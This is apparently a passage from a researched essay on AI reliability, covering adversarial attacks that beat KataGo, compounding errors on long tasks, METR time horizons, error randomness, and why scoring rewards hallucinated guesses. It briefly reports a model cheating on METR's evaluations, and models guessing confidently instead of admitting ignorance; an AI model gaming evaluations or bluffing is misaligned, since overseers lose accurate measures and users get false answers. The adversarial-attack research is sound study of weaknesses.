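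Another of Wang and colleagues' attacks tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't look ahead, but it failed once KataGo looked ahead more than a little. That error resembles a slip that more thinking time would prevent. The ring attack still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, so a lack of thinking time can't explain those losses.

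KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers to test whether this had worked. They also trained their own version of KataGo over nine rounds. In each round, an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo then learned to defend against it. They put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions per move, and every setting in the table is well above that.

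| Version of KataGo | Attack | Positions searched per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with further training of this kind | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
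| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, new attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. The defences helped against attacks that KataGo had already met, and after the nine rounds it beat all the earlier attackers in most games. But the last attacker still won 42% of its games, and the new one won 81% after training with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version of KataGo. Building a Go program on a different type of neural network didn't remove the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, since a program that only plays against itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes.

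These results show that a system can surpass every human expert in a field and still fail at something a novice can learn. They can't refute Hassabis's claim about general intelligence, because KataGo isn't a general intelligence. The comparison favours humans in one respect, because nobody can make a Go champion play endless games against a program that searches for their weaknesses. But people can learn the defence from an explanation, while KataGo kept losing to variations of the attack after training on many examples.

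KataGo might have passed Hassabis's test despite its flaw if experts had been given only a few months to find it. Go experts had been studying superhuman programs for years before Wang and colleagues published their attack, which the researchers found by training a program to look for it. The test's result would also depend on the testers' tools, since automated searches can find flaws that people miss.

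### Definition, prediction and safe use

The claim that AGI needs consistency can mean that consistency is part of the definition of AGI, that developers will have to achieve it before they reach AGI, or that nobody can safely leave an AI system unsupervised unless it is consistent. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while the others are false.

Some researchers reasonably leave consistency out of their definition of general intelligence, and no experiment can settle what the term should mean. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (Noema, 2023), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that language models were already general. They compared the models to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that could run many kinds of program although it was far less reliable than today's machines. Musser (2026) reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera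 y Arcas still separates generality from level of ability, a distinction that allows a system to be general before it becomes dependable.

Hassabis said in February 2026 that developers must fix the uneven performance of AI models before they achieve AGI, according to the Observer (2026). Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he took a similar view in April. If AGI means a consistent system, his claim is true by definition and so predicts nothing. It becomes a prediction if we define AGI without requiring consistency, for example as a system that can do nearly all of a scientist's intellectual work. It would then be wrong if a system could do that work by catching and correcting its own frequent mistakes.

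How much consistency a system needs depends on its job. A system that handles every refund correctly can safely process refunds even if it can't read a clock. Consistency doesn't guarantee safety, though, because a system can do harm consistently. Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* reports that Hassabis described AI systems as "not healthy yet" in October 2026, after autonomous agents had been involved in hacking incidents. Breaking into computers takes skill, so eliminating elementary errors wouldn't remove that danger.

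An inconsistent system can also transform work if people can easily recognise its successes. A programmer can run an unreliable coding agent several times and keep a version that passes good tests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that AI able to engineer a pandemic or attack critical infrastructure could arrive before AGI. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a dependable system. If each attempt to break into a network has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%.

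## How small errors add up over long tasks

An attacker who can keep trying needs only one success. A long task is the opposite case, because a single mistake anywhere in it may spoil the result. Yann LeCun has used this to argue that models which produce text one token at a time can't become dependable. He supposes that every new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. If these errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

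(1 − e)^n

With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 37%, and the chance of completing 1,000 is 0.004%. With 99.9% accuracy, those chances rise to 90% and 37%. LeCun presented the argument at a New York University debate in March 2023. In posts from that time, copied in *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he accepts that training can reduce the error rate e but says it can't eliminate the problem.

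### Whether errors are independent and permanent

The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out, so the dispute is about whether real errors fit the assumptions. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

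Errors ruin fewer long tasks when they cluster on certain tasks than when they are spread evenly. Suppose an agent gets 2% of steps wrong on half of its tasks and none wrong on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks without a mistake, compared with 37% if the error rate were 1% on every task. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the related theoretical point that how fast reliability falls with length depends on how strongly the tokens of the output are correlated.

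Errors are more likely at some tokens than at others. After "New York Stock", the next word is easy to predict, while the choice of method for a proof may decide whether the proof works. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten risky choices and the model gets each right 99% of the time, the whole answer is right about 90% of the time. Errors still compound, because longer tasks usually contain more risky choices, but the calculation should count those choices rather than tokens.

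LeCun's formula depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose an agent goes off course on 1% of steps, but once off course has a 20% chance of recovering at each step. Its chance of being on course settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, and stays there however long the task lasts. If one error in ten can't be undone, such as a payment to the wrong account, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length, but only about a tenth as fast as the formula predicts.

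A computer-checked proof of 17 million lines would be an extreme case. If each line carried a one-in-a-million risk of a permanent error, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. But a proof checker reports mistakes in time to correct them, so the first attempt can have a much higher error rate. LeCun's formula therefore describes agents well only if they can't detect or undo their mistakes.

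### What a small gain per step is worth

The same formula has a hopeful side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it round and ask how many steps a model can complete at a given success rate s. If it gets each step right with probability p, the answer is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a 50% chance of finishing, this gives:

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time |
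|---|---|
| 98% | 34 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Raising accuracy from 98% to 99% doubles the length of task a model can finish, though the gain looks trivial on a test of short questions. Progress can therefore seem to be slowing on short tests while the model becomes able to do much longer tasks.

Sinha and colleagues then tested real models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models, which had 4 billion parameters, got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

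Larger models lasted considerably more turns than smaller ones from the same family, although both could do a single step. This is evidence that scale improves dependability as well as knowledge. Each family had at most four sizes, too few to propose a scaling law.

### Models misled by their own mistakes

The models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so a constant error rate can't explain these results. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error would get about 4.5% of turns wrong, far more than these models got wrong on the first turn.

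One possible reason is that models get worse as the text they have to take into account grows longer. Another is that errors in a model's earlier answers lead it to make more, because its training rewarded it for continuing text in a way that matches what came before. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns so that none, some or all of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

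With a fully correct record, accuracy at turn 100 improved with size, and models of more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect, so scale had largely solved the problem of length. But when errors were inserted into the record, accuracy dropped even for the largest models. This effect, called self-conditioning, violates the independence assumption in a harmful way, because one mistake makes the next more likely.

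Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on, by contrast, were as accurate at turn 100 when the record of earlier turns was entirely wrong as when it was correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest two explanations. Reinforcement learning may train a model to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, or the model may work out each turn afresh because the software removes its earlier reasoning from the record. Removing earlier turns from the record helped models that didn't reason more than telling them to check their own answers did.

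Reasoning also let models complete many more steps at once. Another test gave models a whole list of words in one turn and measured the longest list each could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent and permanent, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

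Adding up numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent has many possible actions and more than one good plan. A model could also split a long list into parts and total them separately, so the test may not measure long chains of dependent steps. But the researchers also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including GAIA, a set of research questions that the Princeton study also used. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Nearly all current systems reason, and the result for reasoning models suggests that self-conditioning may matter less for them.

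### The half-life of an agent

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, applied the idea of a constant failure rate to tasks that take people minutes or hours. He used data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured the length of 170 tasks, mostly in software, by the time a skilled person needs for each. For each model, they fitted a curve that predicts the chance of success from task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which the chance is 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time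 Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

S(t) = 0.5^(t/T)

where T is the 50% horizon. T works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The horizon for any other success rate p is T × ln(p)/ln(0.5), so the 80% horizon is 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about 1/69.

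At the time, METR estimated that horizons doubled every seven months. Ord calculated that, at that rate, an agent's 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after its 50% horizon. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which would shorten the wait to a little over two years. Under this model, if the trend continues, agents will eventually perform any task dependably, but well after they first succeed at it.

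Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are sequences of smaller ones, and that agents were poor at recovering when one of them failed. People seemed to do better. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. A constant failure rate therefore predicts about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes. He also warned that the human curve averages people of differing ability, which would produce the same pattern.

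### Why 80% horizons are so short

METR's figures for later models are further from the ratio of 0.32 that the half-life model predicts. The table gives the values reported when each model was first measured.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
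| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 3 h | about 0.19 or less |

The values for o3 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% horizon for Mythos comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a weaker source than METR. METR has since revised several of the figures. A new set of tasks raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55% and Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a mistake then lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

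The individual time-horizon estimates are very imprecise. METR's announcement, *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks lay between one and four hours when METR measured Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of those under two hours and none of the longer ones. The estimate for Mythos is imprecise because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Metavert also reports that METR couldn't settle on a value for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the model cheated. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

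Still, every ratio in the table is below 0.32, and differences in task difficulty would explain this. Suppose an agent's failure rate stays constant during each task, but its half-life is 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 10 hours on the other half. Over the whole set, its 50% horizon is about 1 hour 37 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. Its 99% horizon is less than a minute. The agent starts failing the hard tasks early, which shortens the 80% horizon, while its success on the easy tasks keeps the 50% horizon long.

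METR's repeated runs show that GPT-5 is much more reliable on some tasks than on others of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on every task, all six runs would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks. GPT-5 is therefore far more dependable than its horizon suggests for users whose tasks belong to the first group, but never works for those whose tasks belong to the second.

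Human working time is also only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. One commenter on the Opus 4.5 announcement noted that the model succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to 16 hours. It also failed some tasks that take people less than a minute. These failures resemble the elementary errors described earlier, and they shorten the 80% horizon even if the model handles long tasks well.

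Because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, an "80% horizon" can mean either the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty or the length at which it completes 80% of all tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimates that the two differ by about a factor of ten.

### Whether the failure rate changes during a task

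Another explanation for the low ratios is that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) tested this on METR's data with a curve called a Weibull distribution:

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the length scale. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. If k is below 1, an agent that gets through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower failure rates throughout, but Hamilton found no link between k and model size. Scaling seemed to reduce errors without giving models whatever makes people's success rate fall so slowly as tasks get longer.

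In February 2026, Ord accepted Hamilton's result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. This makes high reliability look further off. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, a constant rate implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a k of 0.6 implies one of about 15 seconds. The data can't settle the matter, because Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the measurements about equally well, but Ord notes that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of about 20. He calls those horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't report them, because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could change the result.

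The low values of k may come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in a 2025 footnote, rather than from failure rates that fall during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's fitted curve is compatible with a constant failure rate within every task whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. A rising failure rate within each task could also produce the same curve.

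Repeated runs can help distinguish these possibilities. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long. Zhao therefore compares the curve for two successes with the curve for one. A gap of less than a factor of two in task length means that failure rates rise during a task, and a gap of more than a factor of two means that failure rates fall. In METR's data, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

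Another study Zhao reviews, by Merlet Echavarría, supports this. It found that the task length at which an agent succeeds in all four runs half the time is about 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. If the agent failed at a constant rate within each task, it would be four times shorter. Zhao also cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which found that all runs of a task ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

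One would expect the failure rate to rise if mistakes lead to more mistakes. But Zhao's method assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, and METR never tested the same task at two lengths. Perhaps a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for a model. Zhao's analysis, a preprint from November 2026, also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. It gives stronger reason to doubt that failure rates fall than to conclude that they rise. Experiments that stop the same task at several points and repeat it would settle the question better than any reanalysis.

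### Random and systematic error

If long tasks fail, it also matters whether they fail the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divide a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the systematic part of a model's error, the distance between its average answer and the right one. Variance is the random part, the spread of its answers around their average. A model that gives the same wrong answer in every run has only bias. The researchers' main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when all errors are systematic, to 1, when all are random. They usually ran each question at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the questions covered science, general knowledge, coding and AI safety.

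Errors were more random on questions that made a model reason for longer. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared runs of the same question. When a model reasoned for longer than usual, its errors were more random than in shorter runs, though its accuracy was about the same.

A model may reason for longer on a run because it is uncertain, so this pattern doesn't show that reasoning causes random errors. Giving models a larger reasoning budget improved accuracy, and it made errors slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4. The results suggest that an unusually long answer is a warning sign, but they don't suggest that users should make models reason less.

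Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors on all groups of questions. The random share of the remaining errors fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues call the latter trend noisy. They also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, bias (consistent error) shrank faster than variance (random error), which suggests that they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate random errors, and that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

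The random share of a model's error can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a coding agent passes a test with probability p on each run. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, its average squared error is 1 − p. Bias accounts for (1 − p)² of this and variance for p(1 − p), so the random share, which is variance divided by total error, equals p. If the agent improves from 50% to 90% on every test, its random share rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although its random error falls from 0.25 to 0.09. Part of the "incoherence" of capable models may therefore result from their higher pass rates. This can't be the whole explanation, because longer runs on the same question were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more random.

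The measurements give only limited support to the conclusion about wrong goals. Measuring bias and variance requires a known right answer, so most of the tests had clear targets, and the researchers believe that training had already directed the models towards those targets. They accept that systematic error could come to dominate as a model becomes more capable if developers train it towards a badly chosen goal.

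Averaging repeated answers reduces only the random part of a model's error. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Averaging also doesn't work for actions an agent can't undo, such as sending a refund.

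## Why larger models may keep making rare errors

Only a better model or an outside check can correct an error that a model makes every time. Larger models are usually better, but some of their errors may persist because the necessary skill or fact rarely appears in the training data. Others may persist because tests reward guessing, or because developers concentrate later training on tasks that a program can grade.

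### The cost of each extra nine

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A success rate of 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three, so each extra nine means a tenth as many errors. If the error rate falls in proportion to C^(−a), where C is the computation used, each extra nine takes 10^(1/a) times as much computation.

| Exponent a | Computation to go from 90% to 99% | Computation to go from 90% to 99.9% |
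|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.25 | 10,000 times | 100 million times |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 10^20 times |

These exponents are hypothetical. The exponent of 0.05 in the scaling law for pretraining doesn't belong in this table because it describes the average loss on text, and the error rate on a task can fall much faster. For example, suppose there are only two candidates for the next token, and a model's probability for the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The loss on that token drops by only 0.2, but a model that always picks the most likely token goes from always wrong to always right.

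Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described progress in reliability as a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. This is far more optimistic than a power law. Going from 90% to 99.999% adds four nines, which would take four times the work of adding one under Karpathy's rule, but 100 million times the computation under a power law with a = 0.5.

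The two rules can still look alike to someone who sees only the pace of improvement. If developers increase computation by the same percentage every year, a power law also yields a new nine at regular intervals, although each one takes far more computation than the last. A steady pace therefore doesn't show that every nine takes the same amount of computation.

Karpathy's rule is based on experience, not measurement. He had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought self-driving was close. He estimates that the team gained two or three nines of reliability in his five years at Tesla. Much of that work was finding and fixing particular failures, which is different from training a larger model on more of the same data.

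Patel questioned the comparison between self-driving cars and language models. He said self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Putting a model to work in a new field might then be like moving a self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thinks models still have many gaps and software engineering is broader than driving. Patel also pointed out that people make a driving mistake about once in seven years. A coding agent with the same error rate per unit of work would fail much more often because it works without stopping.

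If an agent fails at a constant rate, a METR time horizon ten times as long means a tenth of the failure rate, or one more nine of reliability. METR's horizons double every 131 days, so that would take roughly 14 months, compared with Karpathy's estimate of 20 to 30 months at Tesla. But the real gain in dependability could be slower, because horizons also grow when models learn to do new things, and the assumption of a constant failure rate is doubtful.

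### Skills that text rarely calls for

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) offers one explanation of why errors might follow a power law. It proposes that a model's knowledge consists of separate skills and facts, each of which the model either has or lacks. The model learns the most commonly needed skills first, because learning them reduces the loss most. If the probability of needing the k-th most common skill is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), then after the model has learned n skills, the loss due to the missing ones is proportional to n^(−α).

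In the simplest version, every skill takes up the same number of parameters, so a model with ten times the parameters learns ten times as many skills. Data are a separate limit, because a model needs some minimum number of examples to learn a skill, and a rare skill reaches that number only in a very large body of text. According to Patel, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, so a skill needed for one token in a trillion would have come up only about 15 times.

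Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on an artificial task where they could control how often each skill was needed. The task had 500 parts. In each part, a small network had to say whether three particular positions in a string of 100 zeros and ones held an odd or even number of ones. Some parts came up far more often than others. Larger networks, and networks trained on more data, learned more parts, roughly in order of frequency. They learned each part quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly.

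The researchers then measured the loss of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. For the six smaller models, loss was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.083. The largest model didn't fit this trend. If α is 0.083, a model with the million most common skills would still lack the skill needed for about 30% of tokens. With the billion most common skills, the figure would be about 17%. Cutting the loss due to missing skills to a tenth would take about a trillion times as many parameters.

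On most tokens in real text, though, Pythia's predictions improved at several model sizes instead of all at once, which suggests that most predictions draw on many skills. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a later theory in which networks learn skills gradually and in parallel, not one after another. In both theories, networks learn rare skills late.

If the theory is right, scale can remove any particular rare error but will always leave rarer ones. Once developers know about a gap, though, they can make a rare case common by adding examples, rather than waiting for the skill to turn up in random text. That may be why Karpathy's engineers could add each nine of reliability with the same amount of work, but adding examples only works for failures that somebody has found.

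### Repeated attempts at very hard tasks

Inference-time computation has a similar problem. On a single task, the chance that k independent attempts all fail shrinks exponentially as k grows. Yet researchers had found that, averaged over many tasks, the share still unsolved shrank only as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that a small number of very hard tasks can explain the difference.

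Two imaginary models can both succeed on half of all single attempts but improve at different rates when they retry. The first has a 50% chance on every task, so only 0.2% of tasks remain unsolved after nine attempts. The second has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so it almost always solves some tasks and almost never solves others. After k attempts, the share of tasks it leaves unsolved is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine attempts, 1% after 99 and 0.1% after 999. Each tenfold reduction in unsolved tasks therefore takes about ten times as many attempts.

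If the density of tasks with a success rate near p is proportional to p^(b−1) for very small p, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−b). Cutting that share tenfold then takes 10^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is more when b is smaller because more tasks have success rates close to zero. If no task has a success rate below some minimum, the unsolved share falls about exponentially. With a minimum of 5%, for example, 100 attempts leave at most 0.6% of tasks unsolved.

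Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with results from Pythia models that had attempted 128 competition mathematics problems many times. On each problem, failures fell exponentially with more attempts, while the average across problems followed a power law. The spread of success rates had the shape the theory requires. These models were weak, often succeeding on fewer than 10% of single attempts, so the exponents are a poor guide to current products. But the mathematics applies to any model, so developers can measure how single-attempt success varies across tasks and estimate how much repetition would help before paying for it.

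More attempts help little on the hardest tasks and not at all on tasks that a model never solves. Training that raises the lowest success rates would help more than training that raises the average by the same amount.

### Why a model states things it doesn't know

Some facts follow no pattern, so even a very capable model cannot work them out. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they argue that pretraining produces such errors even when the training text contains no falsehoods.

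The argument compares generating statements with judging them. Picture an exam in which half of the items are true statements drawn from the training distribution and half are false ones chosen at random. To use a language model as the judge, count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Then

err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

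Here err is the chance that the model generates a false statement, err_judge is the share of the exam it gets wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution. If a model misjudges 10% of the exam and the other terms are negligible, at least 20% of the statements it generates will be false.

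The factor of two comes from the two kinds of mistake the judge can make. First, it may accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the exam, but the model generates each accepted one with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Second, the judge may reject true statements. A calibrated model gives all the rejected statements together about as much probability as they have in the training distribution. The true ones receive only a little of it, at most 1/|E| each, so the rest goes to false statements.

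Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if the model gave the accepted statements too much or too little probability overall, rescaling that probability would reduce the loss. The training that makes a model imitate text well therefore also makes it produce plausible errors about things it can't distinguish.

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the researchers derive a minimum error rate from how many appear only once in training. If 100 million training examples each give somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once, then about 20% of further questions drawn in the same way will be about people who never appeared. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating what a sample has missed. With 364 wrong dates for each person, the paper's formula gives an error rate of at least 18%, minus any miscalibration.

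This limit applies to any training method, so it would also apply to a larger model trained on the same text. Adding more text repeats some of the facts that had appeared only once, but it also introduces new facts that appear only once. A web search can supply a missing birthday, but if the search finds nothing, the model still has to either guess or answer "I don't know."

Other errors arise because the model is unsuited to the task, and a better model removes them. A model that predicts each word from only the two before it can't tell whether "completely out of" should lead to "his mind" or "her mind", because the "he" or "she" comes earlier in the sentence. More training text wouldn't help, but a model that uses the whole sentence can easily choose correctly. When the researchers asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1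 spelt out the word and correctly counted one.

Kalai and colleagues say hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models with no training beyond pretraining. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. It would avoid the limit because it isn't designed to match the distribution of text, so its δ is large.

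The result depends on what counts as an error. According to *Innovation* (2026), an earlier theory by Kalai and Vempala did not define truth separately from the training documents. If those documents came from Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counted as a hallucination, even if it was true. The 2025 paper avoids this by dividing statements into valid and false ones, but it still counts a biography with one wrong date as an error, the same as one that is wrong throughout.

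### Scoring that rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A guess with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average, while declining gains nothing. If a wrong answer instead lost one point, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average (0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1), so declining would score higher.

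The scoring rule can change which model ranks higher. Suppose two models have each learned the answers to 70 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 30, while the second guesses and gets nine right and 21 wrong. Under ordinary scoring, which doesn't penalize wrong answers, the second model wins by 79 to 70. If each wrong answer loses a point, the first wins by 70 to 58.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. These included SWE-bench, whose bug reports Mehta used to study repeated failures. The tenth gave partial credit, but might still have scored "I don't know" below an answer containing a hallucination. The researchers therefore doubt that more tests of hallucination will help while the main rankings reward guesses. They propose that the main tests tell the model to answer only if its confidence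 is above a stated threshold t, and that a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right then gains

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

on average, which is positive only when p is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% the paper gives 2, but its own formula gives 3. Because the threshold is part of the question, the same model could do well at every threshold by declining more often when errors cost more.

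The mathematics shows that ordinary scoring rewards guessing, but not how much of a model's guessing this explains. Zhou and colleagues' finding that models shifted from avoiding questions to answering them wrongly fits this argument. But Kalai and colleagues also report that training on human preferences has reduced some hallucinations, including common misconceptions, so later training doesn't only encourage guessing. They also cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which training a model on new information at first lowered its hallucination rate and later raised it.

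Changing the scoring also helps only if a model is less confident in the answers that are likely to be wrong. A model that is 80% confident in every answer would answer every question at a confidence threshold of 75% and none at 90%. Kalai and colleagues cite 2022 research showing that a model's answers and internal activity carry information about whether it is right. In Princeton's 2026 results, however, the most accurate agent was barely more confident when it succeeded than when it failed. Perhaps models have this information but training has done little to reward using it, in which case penalties for wrong answers should lead them to use it. If they don't have it, the penalties will mostly make them decline questions they could have answered.

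Scale alone doesn't change these incentives. A more capable model can answer more questions without guessing, but ordinary scoring still rewards it for guessing when it is uncertain. The same applies to reinforcement learning if the reward is 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else.

### Abilities that a program can grade

Reinforcement learning may also explain why models are so much better at some things than others. Andrej Karpathy made this argument at an event on 20 April (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). He said that traditional software automates what people can specify in code, while current language models automate what people can verify. According to an unofficial transcript (*Andrej Karpathy*, 2026), he thinks this makes models strongest in mathematics, coding and similar fields and leaves them "a little rough around the edges" elsewhere.

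He had listed the conditions in a November 2025 post, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2025). A model can practise a task if it can start afresh each time, make many attempts efficiently and get an automatic reward for each one. Fixing a bug in a program with good tests meets all three. Giving career advice doesn't, because the result may take years to appear and nobody can return the same person to the same starting point to try different advice.

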